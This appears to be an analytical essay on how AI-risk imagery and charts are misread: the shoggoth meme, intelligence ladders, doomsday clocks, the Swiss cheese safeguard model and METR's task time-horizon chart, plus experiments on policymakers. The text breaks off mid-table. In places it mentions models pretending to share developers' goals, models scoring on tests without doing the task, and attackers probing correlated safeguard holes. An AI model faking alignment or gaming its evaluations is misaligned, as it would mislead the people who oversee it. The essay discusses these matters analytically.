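| Swiss cheese | Slices: safeguards. Holes: their weaknesses. Arrow: the path from hazard to harm | Several imperfect safeguards can protect better than one | The safeguards fail independently |

The last column contains predictions rather than findings, based on what each part of a drawing suggests. Viewers may not draw those conclusions, just as people who read about a "battle" with cancer did not become more vigilant. A survey tested how safety professionals read the cheese drawing, but it had no question about whether they thought the layers failed independently.

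### The monster behind the mask

The shoggoth comes from H. P. Lovecraft's 1931 novella *At the Mountains of Madness*, where it is a shapeless mass that keeps forming and losing eyes. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, the earliest known drawing of AI as a shoggoth appeared on Twitter on 30 December 2022, a month after the launch of ChatGPT. It showed two shoggoths. One represented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The other held a small smiley face and represented GPT-3 after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it. Elon Musk tweeted a version in February 2023 that got 72,000 likes before he deleted it. An AI executive with a shoggoth sticker on his laptop told a New York Times columnist that the shoggoth was "the most important meme in A.I.," according to an article excerpted in Genetic Literacy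 Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023).

The drawing roughly matches how companies make chatbots. A model first learns to continue text of every kind, including cruel and deranged text, and later training makes it answer like a helpful assistant. Much of what it learned earlier remains, and users can sometimes bring it out by rephrasing a request.

The drawing also shows a single creature behind the mask. The online essay *Why do we assume there is a “real” shoggoth behind the LLM?* considers this better than believing that the AI is just the friendly mask, but objects that there may be no single coherent entity inside, and that the model may instead be "masks all the way down." Defenders reply that a shoggoth has no fixed form, so it could turn out to be a pile of masks. That is a fair reading of Lovecraft, but the drawing shows one body, and many people who see it have not read the novella.

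Researchers have not settled whether the model behind the assistant has goals of its own. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes a range of views. At one end, the model is a masked shoggoth, an agent that plays the assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. At the other, the model is like a neutral operating system running a simulation, and the assistant is a character inside it.

Some evidence fits the picture of a model as a collection of characters better than the picture of a single monster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes experiments in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Other researchers linked this to "evil" personas that the model had learned from its original training text. But the paper also cites tentative evidence that a capable model may pretend to share its developers'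 goals, and the shoggoth's mask would be an almost literal description of that. The shoggoth drawing may therefore be wrong to present an open question as settled.

Farrell and Shalizi argue in *Behold the AI shoggoth* that language models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. A market has no self or desires but can still ruin people, so someone who thinks of the shoggoth this way can take the danger seriously without looking for a motive.

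### The ladder of intelligence

People have ranked living things from lowest to highest since antiquity. A popular version for AI is a staircase from the website Wait But Why, quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016). A machine two steps above humans on this staircase would be as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees. Just as a chimpanzee can never grasp that people build skyscrapers, people could never understand what the machine can do, even if it tried to explain. A machine near the top would be to people as people are to ants.

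Researchers use similar comparisons. One proposed safety method has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Dung and Mai doubt that it would work for extremely capable systems, and compare the human judge to a gorilla trying to judge a debate between humans.

The objection to the ladder is that abilities do not all rise together. Suppose an AI system scores 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 2 for handling unfamiliar objects, while a person scores 5 for both. The AI averages 5.5 and stands above the person if both abilities count equally, but it averages 3.75 and stands below if handling objects counts three times as much as mathematics. Its place on the ladder depends on the weights, which the drawing doesn't show.

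This can make people too calm as well as too alarmed. Someone who sees a chatbot fail a child's puzzle may place it on a low rung and conclude that it cannot do anything dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns against both errors, because odd mistakes do not prove that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and an excellent IQ test result does not prove that it has broad abilities.

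Defenders of the ladder can fairly reply that it ranks superintelligence correctly. Superintelligence usually means exceeding human ability in virtually every domain, and a system that scores higher on everything ranks higher however the abilities are weighted. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) also argues that it is anthropocentric to count on AI levelling off near human ability. The ladder is a useful correction for anyone who assumes that AI must level off there.

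Neither reply addresses how far apart the rungs are, or whether people could understand a machine above them. Unlike chimpanzees, people can often check work they could not have done themselves, such as a long proof. Several of the safety methods that Dung and Mai review depend on work being substantially easier to check than to do. Whether that will remain true of very capable AI is an open question, and using the chimpanzee comparison means assuming that it won't.

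### Clocks set close to midnight

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created the Doomsday Clock in 1947. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains that midnight stands for apocalypse and that the approach to it borrows from the countdown to a nuclear explosion. A board of experts sets the clock every year. ITWeb reports that the board moved the hands four seconds closer to midnight in January 2026, for reasons that included AI, nuclear tensions, climate change and failing international cooperation.

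The Doomsday Clock moves only when people reset it, and they can move its hands back, so unlike a real countdown, it does not reach zero at a predictable moment. It started at seven minutes to midnight and stood at 17 minutes in 1991. Someone who takes the countdown literally may expect disaster within a few years, while someone else may stop paying attention because the clock has stood within 17 minutes of midnight for almost eight decades.

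The business school IMD runs a similar clock, the *AI Safety Clock*, for "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence," meaning autonomous systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. IMD set the clock at 20 minutes to midnight in September 2025, nine minutes closer than a year before (IMD, 2025), and moved it to 18 minutes in March 2026 (IMD, 2026).

Suppose someone treats these settings as a steady countdown:

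| Date of setting | Minutes left | Recent speed | Implied time to midnight | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 20 | 9 minutes in 12 months | 27 months | End of 2027 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 minutes in 6 months | 54 months | Autumn 2030 |

IMD thought the danger had grown between the two settings, yet the implied date of catastrophe moved almost three years further away. Neither date means anything, because IMD sets the hands by judging the danger, not by measuring time.

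Comparing the two clocks is just as misleading, because each group of experts chose its own scale and a minute on one clock has no fixed value on the other. At 18 minutes, the AI clock has almost 13 times as long left as the Doomsday Clock, which also takes AI into account. Someone could wrongly conclude from this that AI is a distant worry compared with nuclear war.

Simon Beard, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defended the Doomsday Clock to Inverse as a measure of how world leaders are responding to global risks, not of when catastrophe might strike. The Conversation's *The Doomsday Clock is still at 90 seconds to midnight* (2024) adds that the clock should inspire efforts to assess the greatest threats, not replace them. These are sensible ways to use the clock, but people can't learn them from the clock face alone.

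The clock does attract attention. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Inverse that changes to it lead to articles, but that it has never produced public outcry and radical change. Discover's *The Doomsday Clock’s Advance Toward Destruction Mirrors a Decline in Our Well-Being* reports a study that linked the clock's settings to people's health. That link is a correlation, and the events that move the clock could also harm people's health directly. An American survey experiment, *Nuclear weapons risk communication*, found that infographics were the most effective format for messages about preparing for a nuclear attack. This gives some support for using pictures in general, but unlike a clock face, an infographic can include instructions.

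### Slices of cheese

The psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model to explain accidents in complex organisations. In the model, an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up and a hazard passes through. His 1990 version had plain rectangles. According to Bracco and Ivaldi (2023), in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, the slices first looked like cheese in 2000, in a version for doctors.

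*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applied the drawing to AI, with layers such as information security and tests that try to make a system misbehave. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explained the same idea with the example of infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing all fail sometimes, but together they can substantially reduce the risk of infection.

How much protection the layers add depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose a company protects a chatbot with three safeguards, and each one alone would miss 10% of dangerous requests. The share that gets past all three is

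P(all miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did) × P(third misses, given that both did).

If the safeguards fail independently, each factor is 10%, and the answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. If they all miss the same requests, the second and third add nothing and the answer is 10%. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 dangerous requests in these two cases and one in between.

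| How the safeguards fail | Past the first | Past the first two | Past all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1,000 | 100 | 10 (0.1%) |
| Each later safeguard misses half of what reaches it | 1,000 | 500 | 250 (2.5%) |
| All on the same requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 (10%) |

Some people who design safeguards reason as if the first row applied. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, cites Reason's model and multiplies the failure rates of its layers on the grounds that they are "independently-designed." But layers designed independently can still fail together. Two filters from different companies, for example, may miss the same disguised request because they learned from similar examples. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) correctly states that multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently.

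Dung and Mai examined how much seven methods of training AI to behave safely share the same weaknesses. They listed seven conditions that could defeat such methods, such as a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a model that pretends to be safe. Five of these conditions could defeat RLHF and two other methods that are easy to add to today's training. The analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory, but it gives a specific reason to doubt that stacking these three methods would multiply the protection.

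Attackers can also search for the holes. Even if the safeguards were independent and together let through only 0.1% of attempts, someone who made 1,000 unrelated attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) objects more broadly that the cheese model treats failure as random, although risk depends on how a system is built.

Defenders can point out that the drawing does not require the layers to be independent. It shows the danger of holes lining up, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends diverse measures that make up for one another's weaknesses. Dung and Mai use layered drawings to show how shared weaknesses let an attack through the layers. A designer could show the public the same thing by placing a drawing with matching holes next to one with scattered holes.

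People may also miss the drawing's main point. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people who worked mainly on health care quality and safety and considered themselves quite or very familiar with the model. They saw the drawing with some labels hidden and ticked every interpretation they agreed with.

| Interpretation | Fits the model? | Ticked by |
|---|---|---|
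| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | Yes | 72% |
| The arrow is the path from hazard to patient harm | Yes | 48% |
| The arrow is the patient's route through the health system | No | 34% |
| Plugging a hole makes the system safer | Yes | 89% |
| Adding a slice makes the system safer | Yes | 32% |

Perneger scored 67% of the answers as correct, but wrong statements left unticked counted as correct answers, so a person who ticked nothing would have scored 52%. On average, the respondents ticked fewer than half of the statements that fitted the model. They were volunteers, and Perneger decided which answers were correct, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. Still, 89% of the respondents called the drawing quite or very useful, and those who were very familiar with it scored no better than the rest.

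The low figure for adding a slice matters most for AI because people usually show the drawing to argue for several layers of protection. If two thirds of safety professionals did not tick that answer, people seeing the drawing for the first time may not think of it either. They might conclude that developers should find and fix every hole, which is good advice for known weaknesses but doesn't protect against those nobody has found.

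## The chart of how long a task AI can complete

The best-known chart of AI progress shows measurements, unlike the monster, the ladder, the clock and the cheese. The evaluator METR plots leading AI models by release date and time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Time horizons have risen from seconds in 2019 to many hours in 2026.

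Few technical charts have reached as many people as METR's. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that on some days the whole tech world seemed to be focused on its latest update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's test "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

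### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of them, and the researchers averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

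| Task | Time a skilled person needs |
|---|---|
| Pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script, a kind of small program | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

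Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts as successes or failures. Models succeeded less often on longer tasks. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to this decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length subtracts β from the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

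Suppose a model has a five-hour horizon and β is 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39. Since 1.39 / 0.6 is about 2.3, we halve five hours 2.3 times to find the task length the model would complete 80% of the time, which is about one hour. The table gives predicted success rates for this invented model and for a successor with twice the horizon.

| Time a skilled person needs | Success with a 5-hour horizon | Success with a 10-hour horizon |
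|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 93% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 88% |
| 5 hours | 50% | 65% |
| 10 hours | 35% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 23% | 35% |

The real models resembled the invented one in this respect, since their horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

Finally, the researchers plotted each model's 50% horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days (roughly seven months).

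### Common misreadings

The hours on the chart measure how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries the chart, explains that AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. A model with a five-hour horizon may therefore finish a five-hour task, or fail at it, in well under an hour. Still, an axis marked in hours makes it natural to think of an AI model as a worker who can be left alone for a shift. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* (2026), for example, describes METR's founder as wanting to measure how long AI systems "could work on their own."

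Many people also take the horizon to be the length of task a model can be trusted with. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* describes it as the longest task that models can "reliably complete." Poleg writes in *The Task Horizon* that AI completes such work "reliably," though the same page gives the success rate as 50%. METR may have encouraged this mistake, because the chart's caption in the original paper refers to "50% reliability," and someone skimming it could easily remember only "reliability."

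The difference matters most for work where errors have serious consequences. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a January 2026 METR note on the chart's limitations that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the invented curve, the five-hour model reaches 98% only on tasks of about three minutes. Even that figure assumes that the curve is accurate far from its middle. METR says it cannot measure horizons at 99% success, because that would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

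A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Asking it to retry a task that it always fails would not help.

Coast FM reported that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. The measure that doubles is a model's horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In the invented example, doubling the horizon raises success on a five-hour task from 50% to 65% and on a one-hour task from 80% to 88%. Those gains are useful, but few people would call the model twice as good. METR adds in its note that doubling the horizon does not double how much work AI can take over, partly because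 a more capable model may fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

The broadest misreading is that the horizon applies to all work. According to Transformer, people who share the chart often imply or say that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. But METR's tasks come mostly from computing, and horizons differ between fields. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon for software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes for these screen-based tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

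Even for software tasks, the hours on the chart are how long a newcomer would take. The people METR timed had never seen the project before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. When Kwa and colleagues tested some real repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI models did about as well as one would expect from the contractors' times. A repair that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. An employer who takes "five hours" to mean five hours of an experienced employee's work will expect too much of the AI.

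According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review said the chart is often misinterpreted because its measures are complex. That seems right, since a reader has to remember whose hours the chart counts, what kind of task was tested and what the success rate was, and the line's slope shows none of these. The published examples show that even people who write about AI make these mistakes, but not how common the mistakes are among other people who see the chart, or which of them affect what people want done about AI.

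### Single points and the trend

People also treat each point as more exact than it is. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in late 2025, had a horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The researchers calculate such ranges by randomly resampling the tasks and attempts thousands of times and recalculating the horizon each time. In METR's note, the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

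The range is so wide because METR had few long tasks. In the original set, 14 of 170 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR (2026) increased that to 31 of 228 in January, which narrowed the ranges, but the models improved faster than the test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally, because there were few long tasks and their human times were more often guessed than measured.

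The trend is much more certain than any single point. From GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, the horizon doubled almost 12 times. If the estimate for o3 were twice its true value, correcting it would remove only one of those doublings. Many errors also affect all the models alike. If METR chose tasks unusually easy for AI, every point would be too high, but the slope would barely change.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated how much errors in the human task times could affect the results. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known and ignores people who tried and failed. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down.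 But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis lacked the data to test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could change the slope of the trend.

The same reasoning gives less support to claims that progress has recently sped up. According to METR's note, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Sixfold growth is only 2.6 doublings, so a twofold error at one end would change the estimated pace considerably. The note also reports a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks lack completion times from humans, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

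Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Among tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, but both are tenfold increases and look identical on a logarithmic scale. This adds to the trouble people already have reading such scales in charts of epidemics.

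The 80% figure also depends on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the chance of success may halve each time a task gets longer by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay. If so, a model with a five-hour horizon would reach 80% on tasks of about 1.6 hours instead of one, but its chance on a 20-hour task would be 6% instead of 23%. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers for the whole curve, so when a model improves on very long tasks, its 80% horizon can appear to shrink even if the model is no worse at short ones.

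### Whether the trend holds for real work

A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks represent the work people care about. Every task must be one that a program can score. AI companies now train their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best where a computer can check the answer, so the companies train their models on the kind of task that METR can easily test. The models may therefore improve faster on METR's tasks than on other work, even if no one sets out to cheat. METR concedes in its note that avoiding this completely would mean building more realistic tasks than the companies can, which is hard.

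A model can also score well without doing the task. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such cases and rescores them where necessary. These checks address cheating on a particular test, but not the narrowness of the training.

To address such worries, Kwa and colleagues looked for the trend elsewhere. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of problems from real open-source software, the horizon doubled even faster, about every 70 days, though they suspected that the time estimates for its easiest problems were too low and exaggerated the pace. They also rated their own longer tasks for "messiness," such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, from different starting points.

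This is good evidence that the trend is not a quirk of 170 tasks. But a computer can check the SWE-bench answers too, so that comparison cannot show how quickly AI is improving at work that only a person can judge. METR has found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

In November 2026, data from inside AI companies gave critics a stronger case. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from METR's chart for the same models. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the internal horizons at about 16 minutes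 at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

Those ratios are uncertain because Naam did not have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from scores on another index of AI ability. Some of the gap could also come from differences in who was timed, if the companies counted the time their own experienced staff would need. In that case, dividing 33 and 41 by the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would leave a gap of roughly two to eight times. A shorter horizon on employees' tasks also does not contradict METR, which has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

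Naam's other finding is harder to reconcile with the reply that the trend appears everywhere. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly than an extension of METR's chart would predict. If that continues, the chart's slope, which has held up in every statistical check so far, would be a poor guide to AI's progress at ordinary work. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish this, but more evidence of the same kind could.

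A small test by the research group Epoch AI also found a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led Epoch's general index of AI ability.

### The chart in late 2026

By spring 2026 the models had become too capable for the test to measure reliably. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it put a notice on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

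*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence on 20 November. It added much longer tasks, and the exponential trend continued. Most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

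This was near the top of what Cotra had expected. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Extending the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours. Dismissing the chart because of its wide error bars would have led to a larger error than taking it at face value.

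METR also tried tasks that require judgement, with much weaker results. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But it has only a few such tasks and no natural unit to measure them in, so it cannot yet draw a trend line for judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by MIT Technology Review, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

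People who extend the line into the future therefore face two separate uncertainties, the pace and the kind of work. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Getting there from a 40-hour week would take about two doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace and a little over 14 at the long-run pace. Getting from a 40-hour week to a year of work, or about 2,000 hours, would take about 20 months at the recent pace and 40 at the long-run pace.

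Small assumptions matter even more in forecasts that let the pace of doubling change. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, uses time horizons to predict when AI will automate coding. According to METR's note, changing one number in the project's model, which sets how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes, can move that date anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

It is also unclear what a very long horizon would mean. METR's original tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. The note raises the question of whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who does the whole job independently. The measurements can't be used to answer this, because none of the tasks the note describes involves going back and forth with a person.

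## Tests on climate negotiators and state legislators

Politicians and officials also see charts such as METR's, but most experiments on simplified pictures tested students or members of the public. Politicians and officials may respond differently because they often know more about the subject and have a position to defend. The few experiments on them cover climate forecasts, childcare and emails about AI.

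### Climate forecasts at the Paris conference

At the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, researchers interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries about how much the world would warm by 2100. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, by Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, describes more than half of them as negotiators, though its table lists 104, slightly under half. Eight were heads of delegations.

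The researchers asked the policymakers to assume that countries would carry out their existing pledges, and then to give the probability that warming would be below 2°C, between 2 and 3°C, between 3 and 4°C, or above 4°C. The median answer for staying below 2°C was 8%. Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers rescaled the other answers.

Next, everyone saw a possible path for emissions, roughly level for the rest of the century, and the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it. A random third saw only a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the average. Another third saw the same box plus a dot for each prediction outside it. The rest saw the box plus a dot for every prediction. The policymakers then gave the four probabilities again, this time for that emissions path.

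To see how far people had moved, the researchers measured the distance between sets of probabilities. For two sets p and q,

d(p, q) = √[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)² + (p₄ − q₄)²].

An invented example shows how this works.

| | Below 2°C | 2–3°C | 3–4°C | Above 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 12% | 40% | 30% | 18% |
| Models' forecast | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Second answer | 8% | 50% | 30% | 12% |

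The second answer is 0.12 from the first and 0.25 from the forecast. This person moved a third of the way to the forecast, and so gave it half as much weight as their own earlier belief.

Among the real policymakers, the second answer was on average 0.21 from the first and 0.32 from the forecast, so they gave the models less weight than their own beliefs. About 19% adopted the forecast almost exactly, while 18% changed none of their four probabilities. If everyone had moved straight towards the forecast, the two averages would add up to 0.41, the original gap between the first answer and the forecast. They add up to 0.53, so some people must have moved in other directions, and the distances don't show exactly how much weight the policymakers gave the models.

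Bosetti and colleagues argue that anyone without special knowledge of the models should simply have reported the forecast. That seems too strict, since the models may share errors and the true figure could lie outside their range. Some policymakers may also have doubted the emissions path, although they were told to take it as given. The first question had left emissions after 2030 open, so the two answers were about slightly different things.

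Negotiators' final answers were further from the forecast than those of the other policymakers. One possible reason, according to the researchers, is that negotiators were reluctant to contradict their country's position. If so, some of them may have understood the chart and believed it more than their answers showed.

For any given temperature range, policymakers who saw a dot for each of the 30 models were about 16 percentage points more likely to move closer to the forecast than those who saw only the box. Adding dots for only the outlying models made no difference. Showing all 30 had no statistically significant benefit on the paper's three other measures, including overall distance from the forecast. The full set of dots may have led more people to move in the right direction without moving them very far. These results modestly support plotting every expert's estimate in a chart of opinion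 on AI risk.

In May 2016 the researchers repeated the main parts of the experiment with business students from seven European schools, who had spent months preparing to play delegates in simulated climate talks. The paper gives their number as 140 in one place and 113 in another. The students started with similar beliefs but changed them more, and 25% of them reported the forecast almost exactly. The format had no detectable effect on them.

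Bosetti and colleagues conclude that designers should test a chart on the people who will use it. This is good advice, but the evidence that the format mattered more to policymakers than to students is borderline. The students were on average 17 years younger than the policymakers and less confident in their first answers. They also took part after the Paris Agreement had been in the news for months. Any of these differences could explain why the students revised their answers more.

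### Emails about AI to state legislators

The largest experiment on how policymakers respond to messages about AI measured attention rather than beliefs. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff report working with an AI think tank in late 2021 to send one of six randomly assigned emails to each of more than 7,300 American state legislative offices.

Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control emails gave only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about AI's economic and geopolitical importance and the other about its social and ethical effects. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December.

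The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. The ethical version did as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices engaged more if their state had not yet passed laws on AI, or if their legislature had more staff and resources.

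These are relative increases. If five in every hundred offices had responded to the control email, a 34% rise would bring that to fewer than seven. The control email also linked to the think tank's website instead of a story or fact sheet about AI, so the rise of roughly 30% may show mainly that offices prefer reading about AI to reading about an organisation. The comparison between stories and expert information is fairer, because both kinds of email linked to material about AI.

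Clicks also don't measure what the reader came to believe. A legislator might open a story about facial recognition, decide that the technology is useful and vote against restricting it. In many offices, an assistant may have clicked instead of the legislator.

The emails were also sent in 2021, before ChatGPT and the current political argument about AI. In September 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reported that Donald Trump had called warnings about AI a "HOAX." It also reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed an order to speed up a law providing for independent oversight of AI companies and ways to shut their systems down. A legislator who opens an email about AI risk now probably knows which party usually sends such warnings. The stories in the 2021 emails were also not about catastrophic risk.

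Experiments with emails on other subjects show that what gets legislators' attention can depend on their party and on who tells the story. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports that, in an experiment on childhood trauma, economic figures for a legislator's own state made Democrats more likely to open the email but had no such effect on Republicans. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five experiments on substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender included a personal story about drug use or about the reasons for studying it.

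### A story that lowered support

Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that a story can get a legislator's attention and still fail to persuade. They tested messages about childcare on 623 state legislators in late 2019. One group read about Alisha and Jason, a working couple in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two young children. Another read an argument for the same policies without the couple, a third read the argument and a shorter version of the story, and a control group read nothing.

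None of the messages increased support for the policies. Legislators who read the full story were less willing than the control group to act on the policies, for instance by introducing them for debate or asking an assistant for a briefing. The difference was 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 23, so the result is weak evidence in a study with several outcomes. But the story also increased agreement with arguments against the policies, such as the claim that state spending on childcare is wasteful.

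The same messages had worked on the public in a separate study that autumn, where the story increased support for childcare policies in both parties. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators are harder to persuade because they have to weigh budgets, negotiate with colleagues and answer for their past votes. Legislators also use stories to persuade people, so they may be quicker to notice when someone does it to them.

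Most legislatures had recently debated childcare, but AI was new to many of them in 2021. If legislators resist stories mainly on subjects where they have already taken sides, their response to stories about AI in 2026 may be closer to the childcare result than to the AI email result. This is a guess, because the experiments measured different things and the childcare study used only one story.

Researchers can also test whether information changes legislators' positions on real bills. Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center that he briefed about 75 legislators in a southern state on such bills, choosing at random which information to provide.

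### Whether officials respond like the public

Political scientists have often run the same experiment on the public and on "elites," such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Joshua Kertzer combined 26 such studies and found that only 19 of 162 effects differed clearly between the two groups. This suggests that experiments on the public are usually a good guide to how officials would respond.

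Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, pointed out that most of the messages and scenarios behind this conclusion had no clear effect on either group. Two groups that both ignore one message might still respond differently to a message that worked. Guntermann and Lenz dropped 23 effects that they did not consider real tests of political influence, combined others that were very similar, and looked separately at the effects that had clearly changed someone's answers.

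| Effects compared | Number | Clear difference between elites and the public |
|---|---|---|
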